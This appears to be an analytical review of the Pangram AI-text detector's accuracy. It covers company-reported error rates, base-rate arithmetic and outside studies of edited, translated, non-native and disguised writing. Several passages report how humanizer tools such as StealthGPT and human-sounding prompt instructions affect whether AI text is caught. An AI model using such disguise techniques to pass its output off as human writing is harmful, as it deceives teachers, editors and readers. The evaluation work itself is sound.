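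Kharisma quotes an AUROC of 0.9916 for version 4, measured on Pangram's own collection of texts. That does not fit the two headline error rates. At the threshold Pangram uses, the detector catches 99.6604% of AI texts and flags 0.0041% of human ones, which fixes one point on the curve. Because a more lenient threshold never catches fewer AI texts, the curve can't drop to the right of that point. The area must therefore be at least

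(1 − 0.000041) × (1 − 0.003396) ≈ 0.9966.

The reported 0.9916 is lower, so it must come from other texts or from another score. Pangram may have calculated it on a harder collection, such as one with edited or non-English texts. Or it may have ranked documents by a score that doesn't determine the final label, since version 4's decoder combines several outputs to choose that label. Neither explanation implies that the error rates are wrong, but a buyer shouldn't treat the three numbers as results of one test.

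The AUROC is a poor guide for a school. A detector could give its highest scores to the 1% of human texts that sound most like a chatbot and rank every AI text above the other 99%. Its AUROC would be 0.99, but it would catch no AI texts at any false positive rate below 1%. *ARB* (2026), which introduces a set of test texts for detectors, warns of this problem and leads with the share of AI texts a detector catches when its false positive rate is held to 1%. That limit is about 240 times the false positive rate Pangram reports.

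### What the rates mean for 100,000 essays

Suppose a university checks 100,000 essays in a year, of which people wrote 90,000 and AI wrote 10,000, or 10%. The table compares three false positive rates, assuming in each case that the detector misses 0.34% of the AI essays. The last two columns repeat the calculation for a university where AI wrote 1% of the essays.

| False positive rate | False accusations (10% AI) | Flags that are right (10% AI) | False accusations (1% AI) | Flags that are right (1% AI) |
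|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9 | 99.9% | 10 | 99.0% |
| 0.5% | 450 | 95.7% | 495 | 66.8% |
| 1% | 900 | 91.7% | 990 | 50.2% |

The two higher rates are close to what Pangram's competitors publish. Emi cites 0.51% for Turnitin, a plagiarism and AI checker that many universities use, and 1% for GPTZero. He estimates that out of 100,000 papers, Turnitin would falsely flag 500 and Pangram four. His estimate assumes that every paper is human-written and that each company's figure for its own product is accurate, but the gap would be large even if Pangram's true rate were several times higher.

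In 2024, Emi and Spero made the base-rate argument about a competitor, Originality. They measured its false positive rate at 9.24% and wrote that people would have written most of the documents it flagged, since most text is human-written in most applications. That holds if AI wrote less than about 8% of the documents. If AI wrote 10%, a little under half of the flags would be false.

In *Scanning for Pangram errors*, VeryFinePrint (2026) mistakes the false positive rate for the chance that a flag is wrong. VeryFinePrint writes that if Pangram calls a passage AI, there is only a one in 10,000 chance that a human wrote it. In the table's first row, the chance that a human wrote a flagged essay is about nine in 10,000 when AI wrote 10% of the essays, and about one in 100 when AI wrote 1%.

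Small risks also add up over a degree. Kharisma quotes an academic who estimates that a student submits 500 to 1,000 pieces of work in four years. If a university scanned them all at an error rate of one in 10,000, it would falsely flag 5% to 10% of its students at least once. That range is correct if errors are random, and it falls to 2% to 4% at version 4's reported rate. But errors probably aren't random. A student whose natural style resembles a chatbot's is likely to be flagged repeatedly, so fewer students would be flagged, some of them several times.

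### Fewer false alarms at the price of more misses

By Pangram's figures, version 4 is about 80 times more likely to miss an AI text than to flag a human one. Pangram intends this imbalance. Emi explains that training penalizes the model much more for misclassifying a human document than an AI one. Pangram then sets the decision threshold using millions of test documents. In version 3.1, it also adjusted the model's raw scores to make false positives less likely, according to Emi and colleagues. When it released version 3.3, Pangram promised never to reduce misses if doing so would flag more human writing.

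According to Emi, Pangram runs three kinds of false positive test before each release. The largest sets hold 10,000 to 10 million texts from before ChatGPT, too many for anyone to read. Medium sets hold about 1,000 texts from reputable sources, and staff inspect each one. The smallest sets hold 10 to 100 difficult cases, including user-reported errors. Pangram also keeps a list of documents, including the Declaration of Independence, and misclassifying any of them blocks the release.

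Pangram has also offered a bounty for false positives. In *I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty*, Ruby (2026) describes running 1,226 passages from the forum LessWrong through the detector, all written before 2020 and chosen because they seemed likely to fool it. The detector labeled none of them AI-written or AI-assisted. If it wrongly flags one passage in 10,000, the same number of ordinary passages would have given Ruby only about a 12% chance of winning. Offering the bounty suggests that Pangram trusts its figures, but a claimant has to prove that a person wrote the text. That is easiest with old published writing, which is also what Pangram is most likely to have trained on.

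### Limits of testing in-house

Pangram chooses its own test texts, which can change the result a great deal. GPTZero claims a false positive rate of 1% for its detector, but Pangram measured 2.01% on its own documents. The million texts behind Pangram's headline rate come from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages used to train language models. A low error rate on those pages doesn't guarantee a low one on first-year essays or short stories.

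In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices false advertising, accused the detector company Workado of advertising its product as 98% accurate without adequate evidence. According to the agency's complaint, independent testing found an accuracy of 53% on general-purpose text, because the model had been trained mainly on academic writing. The settlement bars Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence. Pangram publishes far more about its tests than a single percentage, but the case shows why a buyer should ask which texts an accuracy figure covers.

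Overlap between training and test material is harder for outsiders to check. Some of Masrour and colleagues' test sets contain texts that Pangram kept out of training but took from the same sources as its training texts. A model can do well on such a set by learning a quirk of the source. Emi describes an early Pangram model that scored very well on Wikipedia articles held back from training but badly on articles that staff had collected by hand. The human articles in its training data had oddly formatted pronunciation guides, and the model had learned to look for those.

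VeryFinePrint tested for memorisation by buying and scanning 45 old books for which the blogger could find no digital edition. Pangram divided the text into 8,029 segments and marked four as AI-written or AI-assisted. All four contained material that the AI text-recognition software had invented, such as a table in Chinese on a blank page. So Pangram made no real error on writing it had almost certainly never seen, though a test of this size can't rule out an error rate below about 0.04%.

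The headline rates are also for English only. Kharisma quotes a miss rate of 1.24% across 18 languages, with Urdu worst at 5.3%, and false positives were rare in all of them. Outside results suggest that misses can be much more common. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), version 4 caught only 71% of the AI writing in one set of non-English texts, although it flagged just two of 20,100 web pages from before chatbots spread.

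Pangram's own tests gave uneven results, even on test sets that outsiders built. Kharisma notes that version 4 did worse than version 3 on every part of one such set, DetectRL, and worse than a much simpler open detector on one part. To its credit, Pangram published those results. Masrour and colleagues caution against relying on test sets after they are released publicly, because a company can train on them.

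New AI models are a separate problem because Pangram can't test its detector on them before they exist. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) reports that shortly after GPT-5.4's release, Pangram 3.2 classified 66% of the abstracts written by that model as fully human. Version 3.3.2 did much better two months later, probably because Pangram had by then trained on GPT-5.4's output. Kharisma reports the company's finding that newer models are no harder to detect than older ones. That may be true once Pangram has updated its detector, but it is little evidence of how well the detector works in the weeks between a model's release and the update.

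Finally, the error rate depends on which verdicts count as errors. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that Pangram rarely wrongly labeled college application essays "AI" if they were submitted before ChatGPT's release. The false positive rate was much higher when "mixed" labels counted too. A university that investigates every mixed verdict should therefore expect more false accusations than one that acts only on "AI" verdicts.

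### Images and video

Pangram's image and video results come from much smaller tests. Kasahara reports 99.96% accuracy for Pangram Image 1.0, released in November 2026. The company took 100 real photographs and had 12 image generators closely imitate each one, producing 1,200 AI images. One mistake among all 1,300 pictures would give 99.92%, and no mistakes would give 100%, so 99.96% can't be the share of all pictures classified correctly. It does match the average of the accuracy on photographs and the accuracy on AI images if the detector missed one AI image and got every photograph right. In that case, the test is weak evidence about false positives, because a detector that wrongly flags 2% of real photographs would have about a one in eight chance of getting all 100 right.

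Kasahara reports that the faster model, Pangram Image Flash 1.0, scored 98.7% on DF26, 29 points ahead of the next best detector. DF26 is an academic test with video clips of people talking. Pangram also compared itself with competitors on 129 real social media videos and 1,400 AI imitations. A detector that labeled all of these videos AI would be right 92% of the time, so the false positive rate matters far more on this test than overall accuracy.

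## Error rates in controlled tests by outside researchers

Outside researchers have tested Pangram on far fewer texts than the company has, but they choose the texts themselves and decide what to publish. In one of the most detailed tests, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of Chicago Booth compared four detectors. The university released a first version in August 2025, and the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American network of economists, published the paper in its own series a month later.

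### Four detectors and six kinds of writing

Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human texts from public datasets, all from before 2020. For each text, they had GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each write a counterpart of about the same length, for a total of 7,968 AI texts.

| Kind of writing | Human texts | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Novel excerpts | 1,000 | 967 |
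| Résumés | 192 | 790 |
| News articles | 300 | 460 |
| Blog posts | 200 | 199 |
| Restaurant reviews | 100 | 133 |
| Amazon reviews | 200 | 80 |

They ran these texts through Pangram's May 2025 version and two commercial rivals, GPTZero and OriginalityAI. They also tested a free detector that OpenAI had built on RoBERTa, an older language model, to recognise text from GPT-2, a predecessor of ChatGPT. Each detector scores each text, and in the table a score of 0.5 or more counts as AI.

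| Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts missed, by model | AI texts missed, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3% to 2.7% | 1.9% |
| GPTZero | 0.71% | 0.3% to 2.9% | 1.4% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.11% | 2.7% to 37.3% | 18.7% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 0.5% to 1.8% | 1.1% |

GPTZero missed slightly fewer AI texts than Pangram overall and for three of the four models. But Pangram flagged no human texts as AI, while GPTZero flagged about 14. RoBERTa missed the fewest AI texts only because it labelled almost everything as AI.

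Jabarian and Imas also reported results using a separate threshold for each detector and each kind of writing, and Pangram beat GPTZero on both kinds of error almost everywhere. They chose the threshold with the highest Youden's J, which is the share of AI texts caught minus the share of human texts flagged. Pangram's threshold ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.000 for novels. A customer can't tune a detector this way without already knowing which texts are AI-written, so these results are each detector's best case. Even then, Pangram flagged 0.75% of human restaurant reviews and missed 2% of Gemini-written ones.

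Some of the AI texts were probably easy to spot. The prompt in the paper's appendix specifies a topic, a length and "clear and human-like" writing, but has no instructions for avoiding a chatbot's style. One printed sample is a refusal by Claude Sonnet 4 to write jokes about people with dwarfism, a response hardly any human blogger would have written.

Short texts were harder to classify. About 160 of the human texts had fewer than 50 words, and OriginalityAI did not accept some of them, so Jabarian and Imas left it out of this comparison. Pangram wrongly flagged 1.9% of the short human-written Amazon reviews and 2.5% of the short restaurant reviews as AI, against 3.0% and 3.3% for GPTZero. Pangram also missed 22% of the short news items by Claude Opus 4, but the published rates imply that this was only two of nine items. Pangram 4 no longer accepts texts this short.

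Jabarian and Imas also put every AI text through StealthGPT, a humanizer, on its default settings. Pangram still caught all the rewritten novel excerpts and résumés, and it missed at most 5% of any other group. OriginalityAI missed between 2% and 21%, depending on the model and the kind of writing, and GPTZero missed between 26% and 77%. StealthGPT can damage the text it rewrites. One rewritten news story, about a failed vote in the North Dakota Senate, ends by blaming "a recent court loss" that the original never mentions.

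### Choosing a detector under a cap

A school may care less about a detector's average performance than about keeping false accusations below some limit. Jabarian and Imas therefore propose a "policy cap". The school picks the highest false positive rate it will accept, x, and sets each detector's threshold as low as it can go without breaking that limit:

τ(x) = the lowest threshold τ for which FPR(τ) ≤ x.

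This gives each detector its best catch rate within the limit. The school then compares how much AI text each detector misses at its own τ(x) instead of comparing raw scores, because a 0.7 from GPTZero and a 0.7 from Pangram don't mean the same thing.

| Detector | AI texts missed, cap of 1% | AI texts missed, cap of 0.5% | AI texts missed, cap of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.05% to 0.3% | 0.1% to 0.35% | 1.0% to 2.1% |
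| OriginalityAI | 0.4% to 13.7% | 0.8% to 23.0% | 7.5% to 51.3% |
| GPTZero | 0.2% to 2.9% | 100% | 100% |
| RoBERTa | Over 99% | Over 99% | 100% |

GPTZero fails at the 0.5% cap on false positives, but it would still be useful to a school that could accept a rate of 0.71%. It gives extremely high scores to the few human texts it gets wrong, so its false positive rate is 0.71% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. Getting below 0.5% requires a threshold so high that it flags nothing.

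The strictest cap, 0.01%, is the rate that Pangram advertises, but 1,992 texts are too few to apply it. One false flag among them is a rate of 0.05%, so a detector can meet the cap only by making no false flags. Jabarian and Imas write that the detectors largely complied with the caps, but their table lists a rate of 0.05% for Pangram under this cap, five times the limit. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged no human texts but missed 1.3% to 2.7% of the AI texts.

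### The poor results of 2023

Older tools such as the RoBERTa detector could perform badly. The classifier that OpenAI withdrew in 2023 caught 26% of AI texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones, according to the review *Reimagining pharmacology education*. The review still answers "The short answer is no" to the question of whether AI text can be detected reliably. Its evidence includes Turnitin's launch claim of one false positive in 100, a rate that Turnitin later admitted could be up to four times higher in some cases.

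These figures are about other products, and Jabarian and Imas dismiss the earlier independent studies as out of date, so they are weak evidence about Pangram in 2026. Turnitin's admission is still a good reason to have outsiders test any detector, since the company's own testing had not predicted how its tool would perform in real use.

### Experienced readers against detectors

People with enough practice can also be good at recognising AI writing. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) tested readers and detectors on the same 300 nonfiction articles, each under 1,000 words. Half came from American publications such as the New York Times and National Geographic. A chatbot wrote the other half, reusing the title and subtitle of each human article.

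The articles came in five batches of 60, and each batch had a different source of AI writing:

- GPT-4o
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet
- GPT-4o, with a further round of paraphrasing
- o1-Pro, an early OpenAI reasoning model
- o1-Pro, with instructions for sounding human

The researchers took those instructions from their own best readers, whom they paid for a list of the clues they looked for.

Readers who seldom used chatbots for writing did about as well as random guessing on the first batch, catching 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagging about half of the human ones. Five readers who often used chatbots for writing did far better. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300 articles, even though one of the five missed every AI article in the disguised o1-Pro batch.

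| Judge | AI articles caught | Human articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experienced readers | 99.3% | 0% |
| Pangram, standard mode | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| Pangram, humanizer mode | 99.3% | 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 85.3% | 0.7% |
| Binoculars, an open detector based on perplexity | 66.7% | 1.3% |
| Pangram 3.3, tested by the company in May 2026 | 100% | 0% |

Pangram matched the experienced readers at catching AI articles, as Russell and colleagues write, but in standard mode it wrongly flagged three of the 150 human articles, while the readers' vote flagged none. GPTZero wrongly flagged fewer human articles than Pangram, but it caught less than half of the disguised o1-Pro articles, while Pangram caught 90%.

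The last row of the table comes from Masrour and colleagues at Pangram, who reported no errors on the same 300 articles. The articles had been public for over a year by then, so the company could have trained on them or studied the six that its standard mode got wrong. A perfect score on them therefore adds very little evidence that Pangram improved after January 2025. It probably did improve, since Jabarian and Imas found no false positives on a much larger set a few months later.

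### An audit of search engines' sources

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero to choose a detector for *Synthetic Sources?*, their study of how often AI search tools cite AI-written pages. They took 200 human texts from RAID, a public test set for detectors, split equally between research abstracts, Wikipedia pages, Reddit posts and news articles. They generated another 200 texts by giving GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 the first four words of each human text. Both detectors classified all 400 texts correctly.

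The detectors did much worse on 105 recent articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated content. Pangram flagged 72 as AI, counting most of its "mixed" verdicts, and GPTZero flagged 73. If AI wrote all 105, each detector missed about 31%. Allaham and Diakopoulos couldn't confirm that it did, and people may well have written some of the 23 articles that both detectors called human. But the detectors disagreed on another 19. Unless those articles mixed human and AI writing, one detector was wrong about each, so the two made at least 19 errors in total, compared with none on the 400 selected texts.

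*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used GPTZero to check 500 articles that Pangram 2 had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero agreed with 490 of the human labels but only 392 of the AI labels. The disagreement over more than a fifth of the AI labels means that GPTZero missed AI-written articles, Pangram mislabelled human-written ones, or both. The comparison can't show which, but it suggests that at least one of the detectors performs worse on real newspaper articles than on texts that researchers generate for a test.

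Allaham and Diakopoulos chose Pangram because it had missed slightly more AI text in their trial, and they wanted a cautious estimate. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and retrieved the text of 19,154 of the sources cited. Pangram classified about 16% of those as AI-generated, ranging from 7% for ChatGPT to 28% for Copilot. False positives are unlikely to explain much of this, since even a 1.5% false positive rate would account for fewer than 300 of the 3,056 flags.

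### How much a perfect score can show

That 1.5% comes from the 3/n rule of thumb, which gives the highest false positive rate that a perfect score on n human texts leaves open, at the usual 95% confidence. If a detector's true rate is f, its chance of getting n independent human texts right is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result is the one that would give a perfect score 5% of the time:

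(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

For 200 texts this is 3/200, or 1.5%. By the same formula, a detector that wrongly flagged one human-written text in 200 would have had about a 37% chance of making no errors in Allaham and Diakopoulos's test.

Epoch AI, a research group, recorded no false flags on 495 human passages, and *Frontier models need only one text* reports none on 9,687. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports two on 20,100 old web pages. With two errors in n texts, the upper limit on the false-flag rate is about 6.3/n, instead of the 3/n that applies when there are none.

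| Test | Pangram version | Human texts | False flags | Highest rate still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | Not stated | 200 | 0 | 1.5% |
| Epoch AI | 3.3.2 | 495 | 0 | 0.6% |
| Jabarian and Imas | May 2025 | 1,992 | 0 | 0.15% |
| *Frontier models need only one text* | 4.1 | 9,687 | 0 | 0.03% |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | 4 | 20,100 | 2 | 0.03% |

Only the two largest tests come close to being large enough to check an error rate of one in 10,000 (0.01%), and even their results are consistent with a rate three times as high. Ruling out any rate above 0.01% would take about 30,000 texts without an error. But a detector that errs once in 10,000 texts would be expected to make three errors on that many, so a convincing test would have to be even larger.

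The rule also assumes that the texts are independent and resemble the ones a customer will check. Half of Jabarian and Imas's human texts were excerpts from novels published before 2000. Pangram has trained on text from books, and few customers need to check old novels for AI writing. Without the novels, the perfect score covers 992 texts and the limit rises to 0.3%.

A small test can refute a very low error rate much more easily than it can confirm one. If Pangram wrongly flagged one in 10,000 human-written articles, it would flag three or more out of 150 in fewer than one in a million such tests. So unless some of the human articles used by Russell and colleagues contained AI edits, which they concede is possible, the January 2025 detector's error rate on newspaper and magazine writing was far higher than one in 10,000. Pangram published the one-in-10,000 claim two months later.

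Outside researchers have now checked that claim. The web-page test found an error rate of almost exactly one in 10,000, counting "mixed" verdicts as errors. But that rate is an average over old web pages, and no outside test of comparable size covers essays by today's students or short stories submitted to literary magazines.

### Who paid, and who had free access

The two largest tests differ in their independence from Pangram. The web-page study's researchers paid for their access to Pangram 4. *Frontier models need only one text* is not an outside check, because Pangram's Bradley Emi is a co-author. His involvement doesn't make the result wrong, and the paper's main finding, that general-purpose chatbots can now match Pangram, does little to promote the company.

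Jabarian and Imas declare no financial or personal conflicts of interest. Two University of Chicago research centres and a Google research programme funded their study. Google makes one of the four AI models they used, but it has no obvious reason to favour Pangram over GPTZero. Their study is the best independent comparison of the commercial detectors, though the versions it tested are now more than a year old.

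The independence of the 2025 study by Russell and colleagues is harder to judge. The US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, funded it, and Pangram and its competitor GPTZero both gave the researchers free credits for their detectors, which is common in this kind of research. The study was reasonably independent at that point, and it reported a false positive rate that was unfavorable to Pangram.

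The 2025 study's three authors, including Jenna Russell and Mohit Iyyer of the University of Maryland, later co-wrote *Frontier models need only one text* with Emi. In *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, Requarth notes that four Pangram employees co-wrote a Maryland preprint that used the detector for a large survey. This is almost certainly the newspaper study. Requarth, a journalist who has softened some earlier criticism of AI detection, still advises readers to take company-reported error rates "with a grain of salt".

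Pangram lists Maryland first among the universities whose "independent studies" found it over 99% accurate. If the company means the test with 300 articles, "independent" was a fair description when the study came out, but the accuracy figure is too high. Pangram classified 294 of the 300 articles correctly in standard mode (98%) and 295 in humanizer mode (98.3%). The later papers written with Pangram employees shouldn't count as independent.

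### Non-native English and other languages

In 2023, Liang and colleagues found that AI detectors discriminated against people writing in a second language. They ran seven detectors on English exam essays by non-native speakers. According to the website GradPilot, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays on average, and 97.8% of the essays were flagged by at least one detector. The usual explanation is that people write more predictably in a second language, with a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, and many detectors treated predictability as a sign of AI.

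Masrour and colleagues report that Pangram 3.3 flagged none of the 91 essays from that study. By the rule above, the true rate could still be as high as 3.3%, and the essays have been public since 2023. Pangram also flagged one of 600 academic texts (0.17%) that had gone through Google Translate. These results are much better than those of 2023, but they come from the company and cover too few texts to show that non-native writers face the same risk as everyone else.

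Later research suggests that the problem depends heavily on the detector. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 openly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native academics had sent to a professional editing service. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the detectors' false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Binoculars flagged almost none of these manuscripts, even though it too relies on predictability, so detectors that use predictability don't necessarily penalise non-native writers.

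Park and colleagues then compared each manuscript with the version corrected by a native-speaking editor. Editing cut MAGE's false positive rate from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised Fast-DetectGPT's from 25.2% to 31.6%. Human editing may therefore make a non-native author more or less likely to be accused of using AI, depending on which detector a journal uses. Park and colleagues did not test Pangram or any other commercial product, so their results are not evidence for or against Pangram's accuracy.

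There is less evidence for writing in other languages. The non-English test in which Pangram 4 caught only 71% of AI texts included Chinese, German, Russian and Italian, but not French, Spanish or Japanese. Its AI texts came from 2023 models, and it covered too many languages to give an error rate for any one of them.

There may be no evidence for smaller languages. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (Ozaman, 2026) tested five free, English-trained detectors on Kazakh, and the worst flagged 81.4% of human passages. With thresholds reset to limit false positives to about 1%, none of the five caught more than 1.3% of the AI passages. Pangram, GPTZero, OriginalityAI and Turnitin do not list Kazakh as a supported language. Ozaman also cites a Czech study that found no systematic bias against non-native writers, so the bias reported in 2023 does not hold everywhere.

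## Tests on edited, imitated and disguised writing

Nearly all the texts in those tests were written entirely by a person or entirely by a chatbot, so the verdicts on them were either right or wrong. Edited writing is harder to judge, because people disagree about what to call a draft that a person wrote and a chatbot then changed. If someone asks a chatbot to imitate a human author, or runs its output through a humanizer, the right label is clear, but the detector's error rate depends on how well the text is disguised. An error rate from one test may therefore not hold in the next.

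### One paragraph, three edits

Suppose a student's paragraph begins: "The river flood every spring and the farmers has learned to plant late. My grandfather use to say the water was his calendar." A chatbot might edit it in any of these ways:

- **Corrected:** "The river floods every spring and the farmers have learned to plant late. My grandfather used to say the water was his calendar."
- **Rephrased:** "Because the river floods every spring, the farmers have learned to delay planting. My grandfather used to call the water his calendar."
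- **Rewritten:** "Each spring the river spills over its banks, and local farmers have adapted by planting later in the season. For my grandfather, the rising water was more than a hazard. It was a calendar."

The right label for AI-edited text depends on whose definition is used. Emi and colleagues at Pangram count grammar fixes and updated phrasing as light assistance, and a change of style or tone as moderate assistance. They count a text as human if the AI assistance was extremely minor, and as fully AI-generated if the rewriting made AI the primary author. GPTZero's *What do AI subclass categories mean?* labels all human writing refined by an AI tool "mixed".

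*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) treats any human text that has passed through a language model as AI prose with human ideas. One of its test sets includes edits that change a median of only 2% of the words. Some scientific conferences instead let reviewers use AI to paraphrase and correct their reviews, but not to supply content.

| Edit | Pangram 3.1 | GPTZero | Desai and colleagues | Conference that allows polishing |
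|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | Human or lightly AI-assisted | Mixed | AI prose, human ideas | Allowed |
| Rephrased | Lightly AI-assisted | Mixed | AI prose, human ideas | Allowed |
| Rewritten | Moderately AI-assisted or fully AI | Mixed | AI prose, human ideas | Not allowed if it adds content |

These labels follow from the definitions, but a real detector could return different ones. An "AI" verdict on the rewritten paragraph could be correct by Pangram's definition and wrong by GPTZero's. The conference would have to decide whether "more than a hazard", which the student never wrote, counts as new content.

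When version 3.0 came out, The Decoder reported that Pangram had admitted that drawing the boundaries between its categories is "more of an art than a science". The free version at that time labelled moderately assisted text as AI-generated, so a free user and a paying user could get different labels for the same paragraph. The label matters a great deal to writers who say they used AI only to edit.

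### Pangram's results on edited text

Before version 3.0, Pangram's detector scored almost every text close to 0 or 1, even if AI had only polished it. Thai and colleagues compared it with EditLens. The older detector was right 80.7% of the time and EditLens 94.0% when separating purely human texts from those that AI had written or edited. The older detector was right 92.3% of the time and EditLens 96.4% when separating fully AI-generated texts from everything else.

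Pangram reports that version 4 of its detector rarely labels lightly polished writing as fully AI. It also labelled 55% of heavily edited student essays as mixed, up from 5.5%. Kharisma says the polished texts in the company's test were student writing edited with Grammarly, Apple Intelligence and Gemini.

The rise to 55% mainly shows that version 4 uses the middle category, "mixed", much more often. It is a large improvement if "mixed" is the correct label for all of these essays. But under Pangram's definition, heavy rewriting can turn a human text into an AI one, so some of the other 45% may also be labeled correctly.

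### Why two studies of polishing disagree

In August, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) reported a far less favourable result in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*. They collected 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, about half from 2013 to 2015 and the rest from 2023 to 2025. They then had Gemini 3 Flash produce three new versions of each abstract, one by refining the abstract alone, one by refining it with access to the full article, and one by writing a new abstract from the article.

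Pangram 3.2 flagged 64.4% of the older abstracts and 80.1% of the recent ones after Gemini refined them without seeing the article. GPTZero flagged 37.6% of the older abstracts and 48.5% of the recent ones. Karr and colleagues describe this refinement as light editing and use it to represent the AI assistance that many universities allow.

The older abstracts are the better test because their authors could not have used a chatbot. Pangram flagged none of the 306 older originals but 14.9% of the recent ones, some of which probably contained AI writing already. If Pangram flagged all of that 14.9% again after refinement, and flagged the rest at the older abstracts' rate of 64.4%, it would flag about 70% of the recent abstracts. That would account for about a third of the gap between 64% for the older abstracts and 80% for the recent ones.

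An earlier study, *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026), produced a very different figure for edited text. The researchers had language models polish peer reviews from 2017 or earlier. Pangram labeled 3.1% of the polished reviews "AI" in the harder set, which used five models and varied instructions.

| | Saha and colleagues | Karr and colleagues |
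|---|---|---|
| Human texts | Peer reviews, 2013–2017 | Abstracts, 2013–2015 |
| Instruction to the AI model | Improve grammar, flow and clarity, and keep the content | Rewrite to sound better and more human-like |
| Pangram version | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| What counts as a flag | The verdict "AI" | A score of at least 0.5 |
| Flagged by Pangram | 3.1% | 64.4% |
| Flagged by GPTZero | 3.4% | 37.6% |

The version change is unlikely to explain much of this. Version 3.1 made the "lightly AI-assisted" label harder to trigger, and Thai (2026), in *Introducing Pangram 3.2*, described the next release as an incremental improvement in catching AI text. GPTZero's rate also rose about elevenfold between the two studies, and it is unlikely that both companies changed their detectors in the same way. The version matters more when comparing Karr and colleagues' results with Pangram's own figures, because version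 4 has a new design.

The score threshold might explain some of the difference. Spero (2026), in *Pangram 3.0 API Migration Guide*, distinguishes the fraction of a document labeled AI-generated from a passage's AI assistance score, and advises customers to rely on the label. In version 3.3, a score of 0.5 is well below the band for "AI". Version 3.2 used an older scale, but a cutoff of 0.5 may also have counted some AI-assisted abstracts as AI.

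Even so, at least a quarter of the refined older abstracts scored at or very near 1, so Pangram would have flagged them at almost any threshold. When Karr and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 for the recent abstracts, the share of refined abstracts flagged fell only from 85.1% to 79.8%.

Pangram called 74.7% of the polished reviews human and 3.1% AI, which leaves about 22% mixed. A conference that banned all AI use and acted on both "mixed" and "AI" verdicts would therefore flag about 25% of these reviews, eight times the rate for "AI" verdicts alone but still far below 64%.

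The kind of edit is the best explanation, because Saha and colleagues varied it while keeping the detector the same. When they didn't tell the model to preserve the content, or gave it the paper under review, it often added its own points. Pangram labeled around 20% of the reviews produced with these looser instructions "AI". When the model expanded a reviewer's main points, from an average of 163 words to 679, Pangram labeled 92.6% of the reviews "AI".

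In the test with the lightest editing, Saha and colleagues accepted every suggestion from Grammarly's proofreader on 100 reviews. Pangram classified 89 of them as human, 11 as mixed and none as AI.

Karr and colleagues asked for a rewrite with at least some changes, which they acknowledge in an appendix is closer to "light generative rewriting" than to grammar correction. Their results follow the same pattern as those for the peer reviews. Among the older abstracts, Pangram flagged 64.4% of those refined without the article, 80.1% of those refined with it and 97.4% of those Gemini wrote from scratch.

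Version 3.2 of Pangram was quite likely to flag a student's essay if the student had asked a chatbot to "make this sound better." That is an ordinary request, and a student who makes it may believe that the essay is still their own work. But the study doesn't show that Pangram flags most people who use AI to fix their grammar.

### What the polishing rates mean in practice

Even a 3% false positive rate is a problem for a conference that allows reviewers to polish their writing with AI. Saha and colleagues calculate that it would produce 2,250 wrongful accusations at a conference with 75,000 reviews, assuming every reviewer wrote an honest review and then polished it with AI. If only a third did so and the others used no AI, the 3.1% rate would produce about 775 wrongful accusations, still far too many to treat a flag as proof of misconduct.

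The risk also depended on which chatbot the reviewer used. Pangram called 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5 "AI", compared with 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.5% for a Qwen model. When the prompt asked for a more personal style, with British spelling and short sentences, Pangram still called 2.4% of the reviews AI. The reviews averaged about 350 words, so these rates don't carry over directly to a long paper, which Pangram would judge from many separate passages.

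There is also no agreed answer on whether machine-translated human writing should count as AI text. Saha and colleagues translated human reviews into German, Chinese or Japanese with one service and back into English with another. Pangram labeled at least 1% of them AI in every combination, and 4.5% in one, well above the company's own result for academic writing put through Google Translate. Pangram's definitions treat translation as light assistance, so labeling these reviews "AI" is an error even by its own standard.

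Karr and colleagues' recent original abstracts are weaker evidence of false accusations than they may appear. Pangram flagged 26.6% of the abstracts in theology and 24.1% in political science, but only 9.6% in computer science and 2.1% in chemistry. At one point the researchers call the overall rate of 14.9% inconsistent with the low false positive rates that detector companies advertise, but they also acknowledge that they don't know which of these abstracts had help from AI. Pangram flagged none of the 152 older abstracts in theology and political science, so subject matter alone doesn't explain the recent flags. Either many recent authors used AI, or their own style has changed since 2015.

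Pangram gave both research groups some free access to its detector, and both published results that were unwelcome to it.

### Imitations of a named author

Epoch AI ran a test in which chatbots imitated particular writers. The group collected 495 human passages of about 500 words each by 99 authors, divided equally between blogs, fiction and scientific writing, all from before 2022. It showed Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro samples of each author's work and asked each model for a new piece in the same style. Each model also wrote a piece on the same topic from a plain request of a few words. This produced 297 imitations and 297 plain AI texts.

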